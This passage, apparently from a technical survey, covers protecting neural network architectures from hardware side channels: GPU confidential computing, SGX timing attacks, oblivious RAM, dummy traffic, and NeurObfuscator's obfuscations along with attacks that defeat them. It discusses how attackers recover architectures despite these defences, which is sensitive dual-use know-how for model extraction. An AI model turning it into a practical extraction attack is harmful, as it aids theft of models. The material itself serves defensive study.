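Confidential computing protects a customer's work from the owner of the machine. The CPU keeps the customer's virtual machine in encrypted memory. NVIDIA has extended this protection to GPUs since the Hopper generation, which includes the H100. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) lists the main changes. The GPU encrypts everything it sends over PCIe, so that two identical messages look different once encrypted. It also disables the performance counters, except in a special mode for developers. GPUs of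 the newer Blackwell generation also encrypt the traffic between them over NVLink.

This would stop the Hermes attack as published, because it relied on unencrypted PCIe traffic. It also stops the machine's owner from profiling a customer's network.

Gu, Stephen and colleagues (2025), in *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified*, looked for remaining leaks on an H100 by reading the whole 16 MB address range that holds the GPU's control registers, four bytes at a time. Turning on confidential computing reduced the share of locations that returned a non-zero value from 7.94% to 0.02%, or 1,042 locations. The researchers asked NVIDIA to explain what these contain.

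Gu and colleagues also found unencrypted headers on the queues that carry commands from the driver to the GPU's control processor, which can reveal what type of command is waiting. The time a transfer took also gave some indication of its size. Most of the queued commands manage the GPU, and the researchers did not test whether they reveal a network's layers. The code that launches ordinary kernels is closed, so they could only speculate about how well NVIDIA protects it.

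Sources disagree about whether Blackwell GPUs encrypt their own memory. *CloakLM* (2026) describes GPU memory as access-controlled but unencrypted on both Hopper and Blackwell, whereas *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) reports that Blackwell's B100 adds encryption. Encryption would protect the weights but do little to hide the architecture, because DeepSniffer uses the addresses and volumes of memory accesses, not their contents. A more important obstacle is that the H100's memory and processor share a package, which an attacker would have to open to tap the connection between them. NVIDIA considers this impractical and doesn't try to prevent it.

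Confidential mode also leaves the computation almost unchanged. Asad and Grunseid found that it had no effect on the speed of large matrix multiplications and did not raise energy use. This suggests that a power or radio sensor would still pick up much the same signal. *Securing Deep Learning Hardware* lists metal shielding, filters and deliberately added noise as defences against such sensors. These defences make a device more expensive or less efficient.

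To measure the cost of the protection, Asad and Grunseid ran the same work on the same Blackwell server with and without it:

| Work | Slowdown |
|---|---|
| Language model on one GPU, well configured | Under 1% |
| Mixture-of-experts model on four GPUs | About 1.5% |
| Mixture-of-experts model on eight GPUs | About 3% |
| Training on eight GPUs | 10% to 13% |
| Language model on one GPU, standard software settings | 35% to 39% |

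Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, which has a commercial interest in low overhead figures, but the paired design makes the comparison fairly convincing. NVIDIA, which has a similar interest, also reports minimal overheads in its own tests.

Most of the avoidable overhead comes from launching kernels, which took 15.7 microseconds each instead of 3.45. In a synthetic language model that launched 181 kernels per step, each step took 2.41 times as long. The slowdown fell to 4% when the researchers recorded the whole step in advance as a CUDA graph, which the CPU launches with a single command. The graph may also help hide the architecture, because someone observing the bus could no longer count 181 separate launches, but Asad and Grunseid did not test that.

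The launch overhead could slow image networks more because they run many short kernels. At 12 extra microseconds per launch, inference without a graph would take up to 0.8 milliseconds longer for a network with 65 kernels and up to 18 milliseconds longer for one with 1,500.

### Timing leaks despite encrypted memory

Research on CPUs shows that timing can reveal a lot even when memory is encrypted. Intel's SGX runs a program in an enclave, a protected area whose contents even the operating system can't read, but the operating system still decides when to interrupt the program. In *DNN Latency Sequencing* (NDSS 2026), Park, Kong and colleagues interrupted a neural network after almost every instruction and recorded how long each instruction took.

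Most instructions take only a few clock cycles, so the researchers could learn little from timing a single one and looked for patterns across many. They first worked out which functions the program had called, then which blocks of code had run inside each function. Different layer types call different functions, and a layer's settings affect which blocks run and how often.

On randomly generated networks, the reported accuracy was 97.3% for the Darknet library, 96.4% for TensorFlow Lite and 93.6% for ONNX Runtime. For Darknet, the sequence of functions revealed the number of layers, their types and some settings with 99.2% accuracy, and the blocks revealed further settings with 90.9% accuracy. The overall 97.3% lies between these figures, so it is probably an average over individual properties, not the share of networks recovered without error. If each network had 100 such properties and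 errors were independent, about 6% of networks would have every property correct.

The attack also assumes that the attacker controls the operating system, can run the network repeatedly, and knows which version of which library it uses. The method doesn't transfer directly to GPUs, because it depends on interrupting a CPU after each instruction. But it shows that encrypting memory does not hide an architecture from an attacker who can time the computation finely.

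### Hiding memory accesses

Oblivious RAM encrypts data and also hides which data a program uses. It keeps moving data to new addresses and surrounds each real access with others, so an observer can't tell whether two accesses concern the same item. This would stop DeepSniffer from finding connections between layers by matching one layer's reads to another's writes.

Hu and colleagues estimate that the defence could increase memory traffic by up to ten times, which they consider impractical for GPUs. Llama 3 8B reads about 16 GB of weights for every token it generates, and with the defence it might have to move 160 GB.

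Even then, some evidence would remain. In the invented trace, the addition moves 2.39 MB in total and the ReLU 1.60 MB. If the protection multiplied both amounts by ten, the addition would still move about 1.5 times as much as the ReLU. Hiding that difference would also require padding the ReLU's traffic.

Dummy traffic adds less overhead but is less reliable. Hu and colleagues expect it to achieve little, because random noise in the traffic volumes had only a limited effect on their labeller. But a defender could choose the extra traffic to make one operation resemble another. If each ReLU read an extra 0.80 MB, for example, it would look much like an addition. This would increase the ReLU's traffic by half, and the whole network's traffic by a smaller proportion.

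Hu and colleagues also suggest using dummy traffic to create false connections between layers. A layer would read data that an earlier layer had written, then ignore it. DeepSniffer's published rule connects two layers if they share even one address, so one small read would be enough to add a false shortcut. An attacker could respond by requiring many shared addresses, which would force the defender to read a large part of the earlier layer's feature map. Hu and colleagues did not test this defence.

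### NeurObfuscator's eight transformations

Li and colleagues' tool, NeurObfuscator, rewrites a network so that it runs different layers but gives the same output. Because it changes what the GPU does instead of interfering with the measurements, it should, unlike encryption, affect every kind of observer, including one with a radio antenna. It needs no new hardware.

| Transformation | Change | Why the output stays the same |
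|---|---|---|
| Branching | Splits a layer into two or four smaller ones | The results are joined or added |
| Deepening | Inserts an extra layer after a ReLU | The extra layer passes its input through unchanged |
| Skipping | Adds the output of an extra layer to a feature map | The extra layer's weights are all zero |
| Selective fusion | Stops the compiler from merging some operations | The operations are the same |
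| Layer widening | Duplicates some output channels | The next layer's weights are adjusted to compensate |
| Filter widening | Turns 1 × 1 filters into 3 × 3 filters, for example | The added weights are zero |
| Dummy addition | Adds an array of zeros | Adding zero changes nothing |
| Schedule modification | Changes how a kernel divides its work | The arithmetic is the same |

The first four mainly disguise the layer sequence, and the other four mainly disguise the layers' sizes.

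Branching can split a convolution by its outputs or by its inputs. Each output channel has its own filter, so one half of the filters can run in one convolution and the other half in another. Joining the two sets of channels gives the original output. Splitting by inputs works because each output value is a sum over the input channels. If $x_c$ is input channel $c$, $w_c$ is the matching part of a filter and there are $C$ input channels, then

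$$\sum_{c=1}^{C} w_c * x_c \;=\; \sum_{c=1}^{C/2} w_c * x_c \;+ \sum_{c=C/2+1}^{C} w_c * x_c$$

For example, if four input channels have the values 1, 2, 3 and 4 at some position, and a 1 × 1 filter has the weights 2, 0, 1 and 5, the original convolution gives 2 + 0 + 3 + 20 = 25. Splitting it into one convolution over the first two channels and another over the last two gives 2 and 23, which an addition layer sums to 25. On a real GPU, adding in a different order can change the last digits through rounding. An observer sees two convolutions and an addition instead of one convolution.

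Deepening works because applying a ReLU twice has the same effect as applying it once. Batch normalisation doesn't have this property, so the extra layer has to come before it. Layer widening can duplicate a channel and split its original weight in the next layer equally between the two copies.

Li and colleagues measured how much each sequence transformation slows down a single convolution:

| Transformation | Extra layers | Extra time |
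|---|---|---|
| Branching into two, by outputs | One convolution, one concatenation | 21% to 27% |
| Branching into four, by outputs | Three convolutions, one concatenation | 38% to 49% |
| No fusion | One ReLU, one batch normalisation | 14% to 15% |
| Deepening | One convolution with 1 × 1 filters | 39% to 89% |
| Skipping | One convolution | 70% to 130% |

Applying any of these to every layer would be expensive, so the tool has to choose where to use them.

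### Searching within a time budget

NeurObfuscator makes this choice with a genetic algorithm, which improves a set of candidates by combining and altering the best ones. Each candidate lists the transformations to apply to each layer. The tool runs the resulting network, records its trace and gives the trace to a group of trained labellers. It then scores the candidate by

$$R = \frac{\text{average LER}}{\epsilon + \left(\dfrac{T - (1+B)\,T^*}{T^*}\right)^2}$$

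where $T^*$ is the original running time, $T$ is the new one, $B$ is the allowed increase and $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. A budget of 2% means $B = 0.02$. The score is high if the labellers make many errors and the running time is close to the budget. It penalises a network that is faster than the budget as much as one that is slower, so the budget acts more as a target than as a limit.

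The search keeps 16 candidates. In each round it cuts the good candidates' lists at a random point, swaps the parts, makes random changes and discards the worst half. The scores settled after about 20 rounds.

With a 2% budget, the labellers' error rate on ResNet-18 reached 2.44. Li and colleagues equate this with 44 edits, which is right for a sequence of 18 layers. But under their labelling rules, ResNet-18 has 23 labels (20 convolutions, a max pooling, a fully connected layer and a softmax), so the rate would mean 56 edits. Either way, the predicted sequence bore little resemblance to the real one.

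Larger budgets brought diminishing returns, because the search first uses the effective transformations that add the least overhead. Branching and selective fusion were the most effective individual transformations, but combining all four sequence transformations worked better.

For sizes, Li and colleagues tested one convolution from VGG-19 with 64 input and 128 output channels. The budget is the extra time allowed for that layer:

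| Budget | Predicted input channels | Predicted output channels | Combined relative error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 64 | 128 | 0 |
| 1% | 177 | 91 | 2.05 |
| 2% | 207 | 93 | 2.51 |
| 5% | 225 | 92 | 2.80 |
| 10% | 176 | 319 | 3.24 |
| 20% | 141 | 413 | 3.43 |

Schedule modification had the strongest effect of the four size transformations. It changes the blocks into which a kernel divides its work, for instance from 4 × 8 × 4 to 1 × 8 × 16. Both products are 128, so the kernel does the same arithmetic but uses the caches differently. Some schedules are much slower, so the tool has to take speed into account when choosing one.

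An attacker could detect some of these false sizes by checking them against the write volume. In VGG-19, the layer's output has 112 × 112 × 128 values, or 6.4 MB, whereas 93 channels would take up only 4.7 MB. A new schedule doesn't change the output size, so the attacker could tell from the mismatch that the prediction was wrong. Layer widening is harder to detect this way because it actually adds channels.

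### An attacker who expects the disguise

The labellers in these tests were trained only on networks without obfuscation. Li and colleagues don't report retraining them on obfuscated networks, as an informed attacker would, so their results show only that the tool defeats an attacker who is unaware of it. Trawicki and colleagues' test of ordinary compilation has the same weakness.

The small slowdown is another reason to suspect that the labellers were simply unprepared. If a prediction needs 44 edits to match 23 true labels, it must contain at least 44 labels, 21 more than the original. If all 20 convolutions took equally long, adding 21 real ones would mean splitting seven of the originals into four each, which would slow the network by 13% to 17%, not 2%. The search can choose layers where changes add less time, but the labellers probably also output labels for layers that didn't exist.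 They had no label for a separate ReLU or batch normalisation, so when the tool stopped the compiler from merging these, the labellers could only omit or mislabel them.

An attacker could counter NeurObfuscator by obfuscating the synthetic training graphs too. Its code is public, and CTC suits the task because it needs only the original layer sequence as the label. The extra kernels also make it easier to meet CTC's minimum trace length. Running the full genetic search on 6,000 training graphs would take about two million test runs, but an attacker could avoid most of them by choosing transformations at random.

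*NeuroUnlock* tested an attacker of this kind by training a sequence-to-sequence model to translate an obfuscated network's layer sequence back into the original. The model recovered the architectures of obfuscated random networks and of obfuscated standard VGG and ResNet designs. This works because the obfuscation tool tends to disguise similar networks in similar ways, and the researchers found that choosing the transformations more randomly made recovery harder. The same researchers tried a different defence in *DNN-Alias*, which makes the layers' traces more alike and so harder for a labeller to tell apart.

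Obfuscation may also leave the network's family recognisable. Splitting the convolutions of a ResNet doesn't remove its shortcuts, and the joined outputs have the same sizes as before. An observer with memory addresses could still find a series of blocks with shortcuts around them, whose feature maps shrink from 56 × 56 to 7 × 7. Skipping adds false shortcuts, but it adds the most overhead of the sequence transformations. In Hu and colleagues' experiment, knowing only the family raised the success rate of adversarial examples to 43%, so a large edit distance doesn't guarantee protection against them.

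Li and colleagues left it to future work to test how accurate a network an attacker could train from the false architecture, and how useful that network would be for creating adversarial examples. Accuracy is a concern because a disguised ResNet can still be a good design. ObfuNAS, a later method, addresses this by searching for disguises that reach lower accuracy than the original when trained from scratch.
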